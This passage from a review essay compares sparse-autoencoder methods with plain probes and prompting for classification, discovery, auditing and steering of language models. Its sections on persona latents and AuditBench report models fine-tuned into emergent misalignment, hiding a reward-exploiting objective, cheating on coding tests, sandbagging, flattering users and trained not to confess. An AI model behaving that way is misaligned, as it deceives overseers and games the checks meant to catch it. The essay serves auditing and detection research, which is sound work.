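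The comparison had become unfair, because the SAE probe now used the whole text and the plain probe still used one token. Anthropic's team had max-pooled the plain activations as well, but that works poorly because a single entry of an activation seldom has a meaning of its own. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore trained an attention probe, which learns how much each token should count:

score = Σₜ aₜ (xₜ·v), with aₜ = e^(xₜ·q) / Σₛ e^(xₛ·q)

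Here xₜ is the activation for token t. The direction q determines the token's share of the total, and v determines how strongly the token counts as evidence for the concept. Adding this probe to the baselines reduced the SAE probes' share of wins to 8.7%.

| Task | Plain probe, last token | Best SAE probe | Attention probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this post hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Is this New York place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |

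The three percentages correspond to 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 tasks, although the paper describes a sample of 60. Either way, the apparent advantage and its disappearance depend on a few tasks.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that SAE classifiers beat plain probes at detecting toxic text, harmful prompts and attempts to get round a model's safety training. This comparison has a similar mismatch. The team pooled each latent's activity by summing it over all tokens and recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, while their plain probe read the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same on-off recording and found that it made SAE probes worse. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cautions against blaming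 pooling alone for the disagreement, since both teams examined it. The two studies also differed in their data, classifiers and methods of selecting latents.

Spotting faulty datasets was another early success. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent seemed to be active on ungrammatical text, and many of the sentences on which it disagreed with the labels were indeed wrong. One "grammatical" example was "An example of these substances be tobacco." Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. (Native speakers had disagreed with 13% in an earlier check, so some of the 25% may be the models' mistakes.)

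Kantamneni and colleagues later looked at the sentences labeled grammatical that ordinary logistic regression most confidently classified as ungrammatical. They found the same problem, and the tobacco sentence was among the top five on both lists.

The latent still did better on the mislabelled sentences, where it agreed with the corrected labels far more often than logistic regression did. But the two had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. For example, if a quarter of the labels are wrong, a lead of 12 percentage points on that quarter cancels out a deficit of 4 points on the rest.

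The researchers had the same experience with a dataset of human and ChatGPT text. The best latent was active mainly on full stops, which led them to a flaw in the data, where the ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop and the human ones more often ended in a space. They then ran the plain probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, and its highest scores were also on punctuation.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

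The best-known commercial use of SAE probes is at Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a filter that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to Rakuten's AI agents. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built the system with Rakuten, so this is the vendor's own account.

The filter runs messages in English and Japanese through Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that works alongside the main one. An SAE with 32,768 latents encodes the activations from layer 12, and a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) classifies each token. Goodfire trained the probes only on synthetic messages to protect customers' privacy, but the probes had to work on real messages.

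The main measure was recall, the share of personal data that the filter finds. Some results use F1 instead, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are personal data.

| Comparison | Reported result | What deserves the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Probe against language-model judges of similar accuracy | 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini, 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1 | any probe |
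| SAE probe against asking the same Llama model | F1 of 96% against 51% | mostly reading activations instead of answers |
| SAE probe against plain and attention probes | higher recall, especially on real messages | the SAE |
| SAE probe against a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller model | equal at marking the exact item, worse at partial matches | no gain |

Goodfire states that the 10–500 times saving also applies to plain probes. It comes from using a small model's activations instead of paying to run a large model on each message. The SAE's encoder adds about 0.27 billion operations per token, under 2% of Llama's forward pass, so it hardly changes the saving, though this doesn't count training the SAE.

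Only the better recall on real messages depends on the SAE. Unlike Gallifant and colleagues, Goodfire included attention probes among the baselines and tuned them extensively. This makes Goodfire's study the strongest published case for SAE probes, but it covers one task on private data that outsiders can't test. The advantage also disappeared in a test on English alone. Goodfire suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because of a larger shift between training and real data, a narrower SAE, the need to classify each token, and the use of Japanese, which Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support.

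The tie with DeBERTa weakens the case for either kind of probe on this task alone. Goodfire responds that once the Llama model is running, each further probe takes almost no extra compute, whereas a fine-tuned model needs retraining or a second copy. This advantage applies to plain probes as well as SAE probes.

### Later tests and newer designs

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI found another case in which SAE probes perform best. They tested how well probes on GPT-4o detect violence, harassment, false answers and the sentiment of film reviews. They trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on 136 billion tokens, then on 7.7 billion more from chats. Their SAE probes max-pooled the latents and worked best with about 1,000 of them.

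SAE probes beat plain ones, so Tillman and Mossing recommend them when little compute is available at inference. When more is available, they prefer to add a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the text and train a plain probe on the resulting activations. This "prompted probing" needs another pass through the host model but no SAE, and it needs fewer training examples. The unprompted plain probes they describe read the last token or use simple pooling, so an attention probe might have narrowed the SAE's lead.

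There are also simpler ways than sparse autoencoders to make up for scarce examples. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe on 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or dishonest answers. Using all the available negative examples, instead of an equal number, raised the average AUC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Doubling the number of spam examples by adding ones written by GPT-4o-mini raised AUC by 0.026.

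One of their results does favour SAEs. As synthetic spam examples came to outnumber real examples by 10 or 20 to one, SAE probes kept improving, while plain linear probes levelled off. Together with Goodfire's results, this suggests that SAE probes may be less likely to learn the style of machine-written examples instead of the concept. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, and spam is easy for a modern model to detect.

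Newer SAE designs show clearer gains over other SAEs than over plain probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found that newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger improvement on the same 113 tasks. Its method, BeFOND, replaces the encoder with a form of sparse coding in which latents with overlapping directions compete to explain each activation. With about 524,000 latents, the best single latent for each task had an average accuracy of 78.9%, against 77.4% for a Matryoshka SAE. BeFOND was trained on 50 million tokens and also beat a Gemma Scope SAE trained on 160 times as many, but like other sparse coding methods it needs more compute per token.

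The differences were smaller when the probe could use five latents. The comparison also includes only sparse methods, so it can help someone choose an SAE but not decide whether to use one. The same is true of *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), which tests SAEs for longer passages on classifying scientific papers from few labels.

Artificial data allow a direct comparison between SAEs and linear probes. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the benchmark with 16,384 known features, the best SAE design detected features with an F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes were trained on about 1.6 million labelled activations, far more than most users would have, so the gap shows what the SAE's code loses when labels are plentiful.

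A supervised probe can't be trained without labelled examples of the concept. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) instead uses detection methods that learn only from safe text and flag anything unusual. On models with at least 8 billion parameters, one method's average AUROC rose from 0.692 on plain activations to 0.806 on SAE codes. The paper also cites Kantamneni and colleagues as finding that SAE probes do better when data is scarce, imbalanced, noisy or shifted, but their study found no average gain in any of these conditions.

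When SAE probes beat plain ones on labelled data, the winning classifiers used many latents. Tillman and Mossing used about 1,000, Gallifant and colleagues did best with the full set or with many per token, and Goodfire gave all the latent activations to a random forest. Kantamneni and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of latents in the probe and with the SAE's L0. Because a probe is harder to interpret when it uses more latents, the SAE probes with the strongest evidence of higher accuracy are also the hardest to interpret.

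### What readable weights are worth

The most readable SAE probe uses a single latent. For some of the 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues report the best latent's AUC and the description that GPT-4o wrote for it, which we can set beside the plain probe's score:

| Task | Description of the best latent | Best latent | Plain probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase "living room" | rooms in a house, particularly living rooms | 0.999 | 1.000 |
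| Fake news | conspiracy theories and secretive organisations | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| Spam text messages | text messaging and SMS | 0.907 | 0.999 |
| ChatGPT or human text | statistical or numerical data | 0.816 | 0.975 |

For "living room", the single latent detects the concept almost as well as the plain probe. For spam, the single latent ranks a random genuine message above a random spam message 9.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the plain probe. Other concepts may have no usable latent. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, but no individual latent passed the paper's checks for that task.

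A good description can show what a classifier has actually learned. From the description for fake news, a reader can see that the detector may miss false stories that don't involve conspiracies. In a task about whether a text concerns causes, the best latent scored 0.947, but its description was questions beginning with "Why?", so a reader will know not to expect the classifier to work on statements.

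But descriptions can also be misleading. The latent in the last row of the table was active mainly on full stops, which have little to do with statistics. The researchers found the flaw in the dataset by looking at the text that activated the latent, much as they later did with the plain probe. Another latent identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, although its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A third was described in terms of mathematical and programming notation but seemed to track the length of the text, and it scored at least 0.988 on four unrelated tasks.

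Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether latent descriptions help people repair a classifier. They asked OpenAI's o1 model to rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to a task, then dropped the least relevant ones. This raised the "living room" probe's AUC on French sentences by 0.024, which was small compared with the drop from English to French. The ranking was also unreliable. The latent that o1 ranked last, described as scientific equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences, at 0.648, compared with 0.640 for the "living room" latent.

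A plain probe's top examples revealed the same faults as the latents in both datasets that the researchers examined closely. Reading top examples is likely to work less well when a probe relies on several shortcuts. Suppose a probe for machine-written text gives 3 points for a final full stop and 1 point for formal vocabulary. Its top examples will have both, but the full stop is more obvious. A reader could find the second shortcut by looking only at texts that end in a full stop, but would have to think of doing so. An SAE probe with a latent for each shortcut would show them separately.

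Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and a practical one. For popular models, sites such as Neuronpedia already provide descriptions and examples for each latent, so a reader with a ready-made SAE can check a suspicious latent in minutes. Someone who wants that help can still classify with a plain probe, which is more accurate, and use the SAE's latents to decide what to check in the training data.

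## Finding unknown faults and patterns

Discovery means finding a property that nobody had named or labelled. Suppose a chatbot gives only positive feedback to one company's employees and treats everyone else normally. Until someone suspects this, there are no labelled examples for training a linear probe, so an SAE should be compared with methods that don't need labels. An investigator could read the chatbot's replies, ask it about its habits, group its replies by similarity, or have a second language model summarise them. An SAE's added benefit is whatever it finds that these methods miss, or finds with fewer resources.

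### The argument for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs suit this task even though they lose to simpler methods on others. They sort published results by whether the researcher names the concept in advance. The researcher does so in Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 probing tasks and in a benchmark of 500 concepts, where four simpler methods, including plain prompting, beat the SAE at detection. In the applications where SAEs have done well, the concept is the answer to a question, such as which properties of a headline predict clicks. The concept may be a familiar one, such as surprise, but the researcher may not have known that it predicts clicks.

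This distinction fits the studies they cite, but they drew it after seeing the results and examine only two successes in detail. It needs testing on new cases.

They attribute the losses to the information an SAE discards, and to language models following instructions well enough for a prompt to steer them. They think the successes come from an SAE reducing endless possible concepts to a list that a researcher can search.

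The entries on the list also have to be precise. In a 2025 study that Peng and colleagues discuss, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit" were already active, and the second line did end in "rabbit". The model had apparently planned its rhyme. A latent for animals in general would not have shown whether it had. But a language model can also write a long list of precise concepts, so we would have to compare the two lists to know whether the SAE's is better.

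Researchers can check a discovery without the SAE. Once they have a hypothesis about headlines, they can label the headlines directly and test it. A latent that misses half of the relevant headlines can therefore still lead them to a true hypothesis, although it would make a poor detector. Testing protects against false discoveries, but a pattern will be missing from the list of candidates if the SAE has no latent for it. An SAE trained with another seed may produce a different list.

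Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think the most important problems involve known concepts. Those researchers would see success at discovery as little reason to do more work on SAEs.

### Hypotheses about text

The best evidence for the argument comes from a method that Rajiv Movva, a joint first author of the position paper, published with colleagues in 2025. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes its three steps. An SAE turns each document's embedding into a sparse code. A statistical model, such as a regression with an L1 penalty, then selects the few latents that best predict an outcome. Finally, a language model compares documents that strongly activate a latent with documents that don't, and writes a hypothesis such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

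Peng and colleagues report that this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, fitting a topic model or counting short word sequences, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. It also did better than selecting entries of the embedding directly, which is an especially useful comparison because it removes only the SAE. However, the results date from 2025, and the prompting baseline improves with each new language model.

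The same approach has exposed odd patterns in the human judgements that developers use to train chatbots. People often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject responses that stressed environmental sustainability.

A latent can also predict an outcome only because both are related to a third factor. Suppose sports headlines get more clicks and also contain more exclamation marks. The statistical model might then select a latent for exclamation marks, even if punctuation has no effect on clicks. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* lets the researcher control for known factors, such as topic, so that the model selects latents that predict clicks among headlines on the same topic.

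Searching many latents also produces chance matches, so *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) generates many hypotheses and checks them with formal tests designed for large numbers of them. A simple safeguard is to choose ten latents using half of the documents and test them on the other half. The significance threshold for each latent is then 0.5%, a tenth of the usual 5%, whereas testing 65,536 latents at once would require a threshold of about 0.00008%. If a language model reads the documents and proposes ten hypotheses, those also need to be tested on fresh documents.

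### Comparing models and datasets

An SAE can also help find differences between two language models. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) looked for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another. They represented each word by a 768-number embedding of its context and appended the probabilities that the two models gave to the word. They then trained an SAE with 3,000 latents on about 80 million words and kept the latents whose top examples showed a clear gap between the models.

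The larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and dialect. The method also revealed differences in how well models predict particular kinds of formatting and grammar, even between models with nearly the same average score. But Tjuatja and Neubig judged the results mainly by inspection. Earlier work on the same problem grouped examples with ordinary clustering, and we can't tell how much the SAE added without running clustering on the same vectors.

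Ready-made SAEs reduce the cost of this kind of work. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to comparing datasets, finding correlations, clustering and search. Of the SAE's 65,536 latents, 61,521 already had descriptions, so the researchers paid only to relabel a few.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared an SAE method with a cheaper one in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (February 2026). The cheaper method uses a language model to describe the differences between two models' behaviour. They scored the descriptions on how well they generalised and how interesting and abstract they were. An improved version of the language-model method performed about as well as the SAE method and usually found more abstract differences. There is therefore little reason to train an SAE just to get a general account of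 how a new model behaves differently.

### Choosing training data

SAEs can also help find what a training set lacks. In *Less is Enough*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) run an SAE on a large collection of text related to a task and on the existing training set. They use GPT-4o-mini to identify which latents are relevant to the task. The gaps are the relevant latents that are active in the collection but never in the training set. They then use a language model to write examples for each gap, and keep only those that activate the right latent. If 200 relevant latents are active in the collection and 120 of them are also active in the training set, the training set's coverage is 60%.

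*Teach the Way It Thinks* (Jing, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses SAEs to select, order and group maths problems for reinforcement learning. *Follow the Features* (Swift and Psounis, 2026) selects 100 examples that strongly express a dataset's most prominent latents.

| Study and test | SAE method | Best rival without an SAE | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, detecting toxic text | 62.6 | 58.8 | 49.6 |
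| Li and colleagues, win rate at following instructions | 21.3 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Jing and colleagues, maths, 1.5 billion parameters | 52.6 | 50.6 | 49.5 |
| Jing and colleagues, maths, 7 billion parameters | 61.9 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| Swift and Psounis, Llama 3.1 8B, combined score | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Swift and Psounis, Qwen 3 8B, combined score | 20.5 | 22.6 | 18.9 |

Li and colleagues report the largest gains. With 2,000 synthetic examples, their method had a win rate comparable to that of MAGPIE, which used 300,000. But part of the gain may come from the large collection of task-related text that their method uses. Four of the seven methods they compared it with, including MAGPIE, generate data from few or no starting examples. A closer comparison would be to give a language model the same collection and ask it to list what the training set lacks.

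The lead on toxic text also seems to depend on the settings. In later experiments, the same Llama model again started from 39.0 but reached only 49.1, below six of the seven rivals in the main comparison. Those experiments may have used fewer synthetic examples. Li and colleagues also say that latents from a single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, where their early results were weaker.

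With SAE-based data selection, Jing and colleagues' smaller model reached a target accuracy in an average of 310 training steps, 42% fewer than the 537 it needed without any data selection. The fastest method without an SAE took about 463. On the larger model, the best competing method was GAINRL, which orders problems using the host model's plain activations. It came within half a point of the SAE method's accuracy and needed about 250 steps, compared with 223. Encoding all 103,022 problems took about one hour on an A800 GPU, not counting the time to train the SAEs and have a small model attempt the problems.

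Swift and Psounis's method came first on Llama but last of the three selection methods on Qwen. The Llama result rests on very few examples, because the combined score depends mostly on a win rate of 0.95% on 300 prompts, or fewer than three wins per run. Win rates on Qwen were higher, between 12% and 16%.

### Persona latents

SAEs can also be used to look for the cause of a known fault. Researchers found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated why, using an SAE with 2.1 million latents trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o.

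Wang and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activity rose after fine-tuning. They amplified each of about 1,000 top-ranked latents in the original model and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers. The strongest was active on speech by morally dubious characters and on prompts that assign the model a persona to get around its safety training. Several others were active on sarcasm. They suggest that the model learned such characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers amplifies these characters, who behave badly in general.

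Wang and colleagues also rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for giving wrong answers. Its reasoning then sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT", so anyone reading it could have guessed that personas were involved without training an SAE. GPT-4o writes no such reasoning, so this method wouldn't work on it. Wang and colleagues say they made progress faster with SAEs than with simpler ways of finding directions in the activations, but they offer this as their experience and give no timings. Correcting the behaviour didn't require an SAE either, since fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored it to normal.

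The toxic persona latent may be more valuable as an early warning. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The latent was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, whose misalignment score was also 0%. However, other behavioural tests showed that this model had become more deceptive, so a wider set of tests would also have detected the problem. Once researchers know about the persona, they can also label examples of it and train a linear probe to monitor for it. Wang and colleagues' results don't show that the latent would work better than such a probe.

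Wang and colleagues also tried ranking the latents without the 44 prompts, using only the text on which they had fine-tuned the model. The toxic persona latent and three sarcastic ones were still among the top 100. An investigator who didn't know about the misalignment might have become suspicious after reading the descriptions of those 100 latents. But finding which latents caused the bad behaviour still required a test for that behaviour.

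In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar changes in four open-weight models. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became more active, and those for safety and the assistant's identity became less active. The persona explanation is therefore unlikely to be specific to GPT-4o or to one SAE. When they traced the latents to a million web documents, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. But they concluded that relevant subject matter alone isn't enough to cause emergent misalignment, and that the structure of the responses or the phrasing of machine-written text also matters.

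Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a language model could readily detect it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. Their SAE helped explain a fault that others had found by looking at outputs.

### Audits for hidden behaviour

In an alignment audit, auditors search for unwanted behaviour that they haven't identified in advance. In a 2025 Anthropic exercise, four teams examined a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to conceal this objective. Three of them found the objective. We can't tell from this result what an SAE contributed, because a team that already knows the answer can't repeat the search without the SAE.

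In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model, which can start afresh each time. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents that described it. The researchers then trained the models not to confess.

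The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens, then had to submit ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone.

The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the target's responses. One had the target continue raw text without the usual chat format and raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the target write the user's side of a conversation and reached 53.2%, and a third supplied the opening words of the target's reply and reached 51.6%. The SAE helped little on any type of target model.

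The SAE did help in one case, where a model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With the SAE, it saw descriptions of latents about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. But two of the prompting tools each succeeded in 15 runs, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe activations in words, succeeded in 14. The model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune the tools, so all of these results may be better than they would be on a new model.

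On another model, the investigator failed to follow a useful clue from the SAE. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE's output mentioned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might get more from the same output.

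The design also put the SAE at a disadvantage. It processed the target's activations on 50 fixed prompts, whereas the prompting tools could generate up to 100 new ones at a time and use hints from the investigator. If a model behaves differently only when a user claims to work at Anthropic, general prompts may reveal nothing. The SAE was also trained on the original Llama model, so it may have lacked latents for what the later training added. However, activation oracles used the same 50 prompts and did better than chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

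Prompting won't always be enough. In another exercise from 2025, auditors without access to the models' internals couldn't identify models that deliberately underperformed. But the AuditBench results suggest that the distinction Peng and colleagues draw doesn't predict when an SAE will help. The investigator didn't know the hidden behaviours in advance, yet methods that generate and read more text found them more often than SAEs did.

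### Why discovery is hard to score

Published examples tend to be the successes. A paper can describe ten latents that led to useful findings without saying how many did not, or how many real faults the SAE missed. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig rewrote inaccurate descriptions by hand and discarded groups that made no sense. That is a reasonable way to produce a useful list, but it makes the automatic method look more reliable than it is, and the time spent on this manual work should be counted when judging whether the SAE was worth using.

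False leads also hinder an investigation. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, one tool altered the target's activations to make it more honest. The target then often reported faults it didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on them. The investigator's success rate fell to 22.3%. A latent with a misleading description could also waste an investigator's effort. Allowing ten guesses hides some of this harm, because a run counts as a success even if nine of them are wrong.

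Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, because narrow fine-tuning changes a small, easily interpreted part of what a model represents. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more diffuse. But the AuditBench models were specially trained to hide their faults, and many models with real faults are not, so planted faults could also be harder to find in some respects. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models given the easiest type of training and 22.2% on those given the hardest.

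It can even be unclear what the right answer is. The original Llama model has quirks of its own, and an investigator who correctly reports one gets no credit because it isn't the planted behaviour.

### A test with a fixed budget and held-out faults

A better test would give every method the same budget for computing, language-model calls and human time, and would count a share of the SAE's training against its budget. The same investigator would audit the same models with chat alone, with the best prompting tools, with an activation oracle and with an SAE. The investigator could choose which text to run the SAE on.

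Two controls would show where any gain comes from. A frozen SAE would test whether the trained latents matter. A trained SAE with its descriptions shuffled among the latents would test whether the descriptions need to match their latents. If the shuffled descriptions help as much as the correctly matched ones, the investigator is benefiting from a list of ideas to try, which a language model could provide with less compute.

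The people who build and tune the tools must not know the faults in the final test. AuditBench partly meets this condition, since its developers tuned their tools on only 6 of its 14 behaviours. The test should also include real faults, such as ones that users reported only after a model's release, with auditors examining the pre-release version. If the auditor is a language model, its training data must not contain those reports. Some models should have no planted fault, so that the test also measures false alarms.

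A study needs many faults to detect a small gain. If one method finds 35% of faults and another finds 45%, the study needs about 370 different faults per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It needs fewer if every method audits the same models, but repeating the same audit 16 times is no substitute for testing new faults.

The results should also list the faults each method found. In AuditBench, one tool supplied summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. It lowered the overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%, but it raised the number of runs that found one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, from 17 to 41 out of 64. An SAE with a low average success rate could be worth running alongside prompting if it reliably found faults that prompting missed.

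## Changing model behaviour through features

Once an auditor suspects that a latent lies behind an unwanted behaviour, the obvious next step is to turn the latent down and see whether the behaviour stops. Changing a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its output, is called steering. For a steering edit to count as interpretable, it has to meet three requirements:

- It has the intended effect. Amplifying a "recipe" latent makes the model write about recipes.
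- It leaves the rest alone. The model still answers the question, writes fluently and knows what it knew before.
- The latent's label predicts what happens. Someone who had read only the word "recipe" could have said in advance what the edit would do.

An edit can have a strong effect but fail the requirement that the latent's label predict that effect. For example, amplifying a latent labelled "recipe" might make the model write about France.

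### Adding, clamping and ablating

Let d be a latent's decoder direction and z its current value. The simplest edit adds the direction to the activation with some strength α:

x′ = x + αd

Clamping sets the latent to a chosen value instead. The researcher encodes x, replaces z with α, decodes the result and adds back the reconstruction error e = x − x̂. The other latents and the error stay as they were, so they cancel out, leaving

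x′ = x + (α − z)d

Ablation is clamping to zero, which gives x′ = x − zd.

In the worked example from the first section, the French recipe had the activation (3, −2), and the recipe latent, which points along (0, −1), had a value of 1.5. Adding the direction with strength 4 gives (3, −6). Clamping the latent to 4 raises it by only 2.5 and gives (3, −4.5). On the newspaper article, where the latent is off, both edits give (3, −3.6).

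Instead of adding the error back, researchers can compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, so that both runs contain the same error.

Adding a decoder direction requires storing n numbers and doing n additions per token, the same as adding a steering vector from any other source. An SAE is therefore worth the extra compute here only if it supplies better directions or makes them easier to find.

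### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with the alternatives on a large scale. It used two layers from each of the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and 500 concepts per layer, sampled from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. The methods that learn from examples got 144 texts for each concept. Half of these contained the concept, and GPT-4o-mini wrote that half.

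Each method then had to make the model work the concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and being fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score 0. Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths per concept, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

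| Method | Average score | Wins against the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoReFT (fine-tuned edits to activations) | 0.741 | 89.0% |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts per layer) | 0.676 | 88.8% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 (one trained direction per concept) | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
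| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.165 | – |
| SAE latent, chosen with the 144 examples | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 43.0% |

The difference-in-means vector is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It requires no training, yet it did better than the SAE.

The lowest score above zero is 1, so an average of 0.165 means at most one SAE-steered answer in six scored above zero on all three criteria. At least 45% of prompted answers did. Stronger steering made answers follow the instruction less well, whichever method supplied the direction. Clamping the SAE latents instead of adding their directions nearly halved the SAE score, to 0.088.

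The two SAE rows show that detecting a concept is a different ability from producing it. Using the labelled examples to choose the latent raised the SAE's average AUROC for detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

Taking the concepts from SAE labels both helped and hurt the SAE. It ensured that every concept came with a latent, but if the label was wrong, the SAE had to produce a concept that its latent didn't represent, while the other methods learned from examples of the concept itself. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the result.

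### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the benchmark had used the wrong latents. They distinguish latents that respond to something in the input from latents that change the output in a particular way, and they score each latent on both.

Both scores start from the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction promotes most, which one finds by multiplying the direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. They take the listed token that then ranks highest and compute

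P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without amplification. Computing it takes one or two forward passes per latent and no labelled data.

One latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat the word "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. High input scores were typical of early layers and high output scores of late ones. Both scores were usually low in the middle layers, where researchers often place SAEs.

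Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents above a minimum output score:

| | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE in the new test, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE in the new test, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

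The two- to threefold improvement they report compares the last SAE row with the first. But their SAE already scored much higher than the published one before selection. Selection multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

The selected latents also cover fewer concepts. The scores for prompting and fine-tuning are averages over all 500 concepts, while the SAE's average leaves out every concept whose latent failed the test. In a sample of latents from all layers, even a much looser minimum of 0.01 removed about 60% of them. Someone who needs one of the missing concepts has to find another latent or use another method.

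### The comparison in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the labels instead. They relabelled latents using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". For each post, they recorded the share of tokens on which each latent was active, then looked for latents whose activity matched a tag. After removing rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches.

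On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, though still less well than prompting. Randomly sampled latents with their old labels did about as badly as before. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so matching latents to labelled text may achieve much of what Arad and colleagues achieved by measuring their effects.

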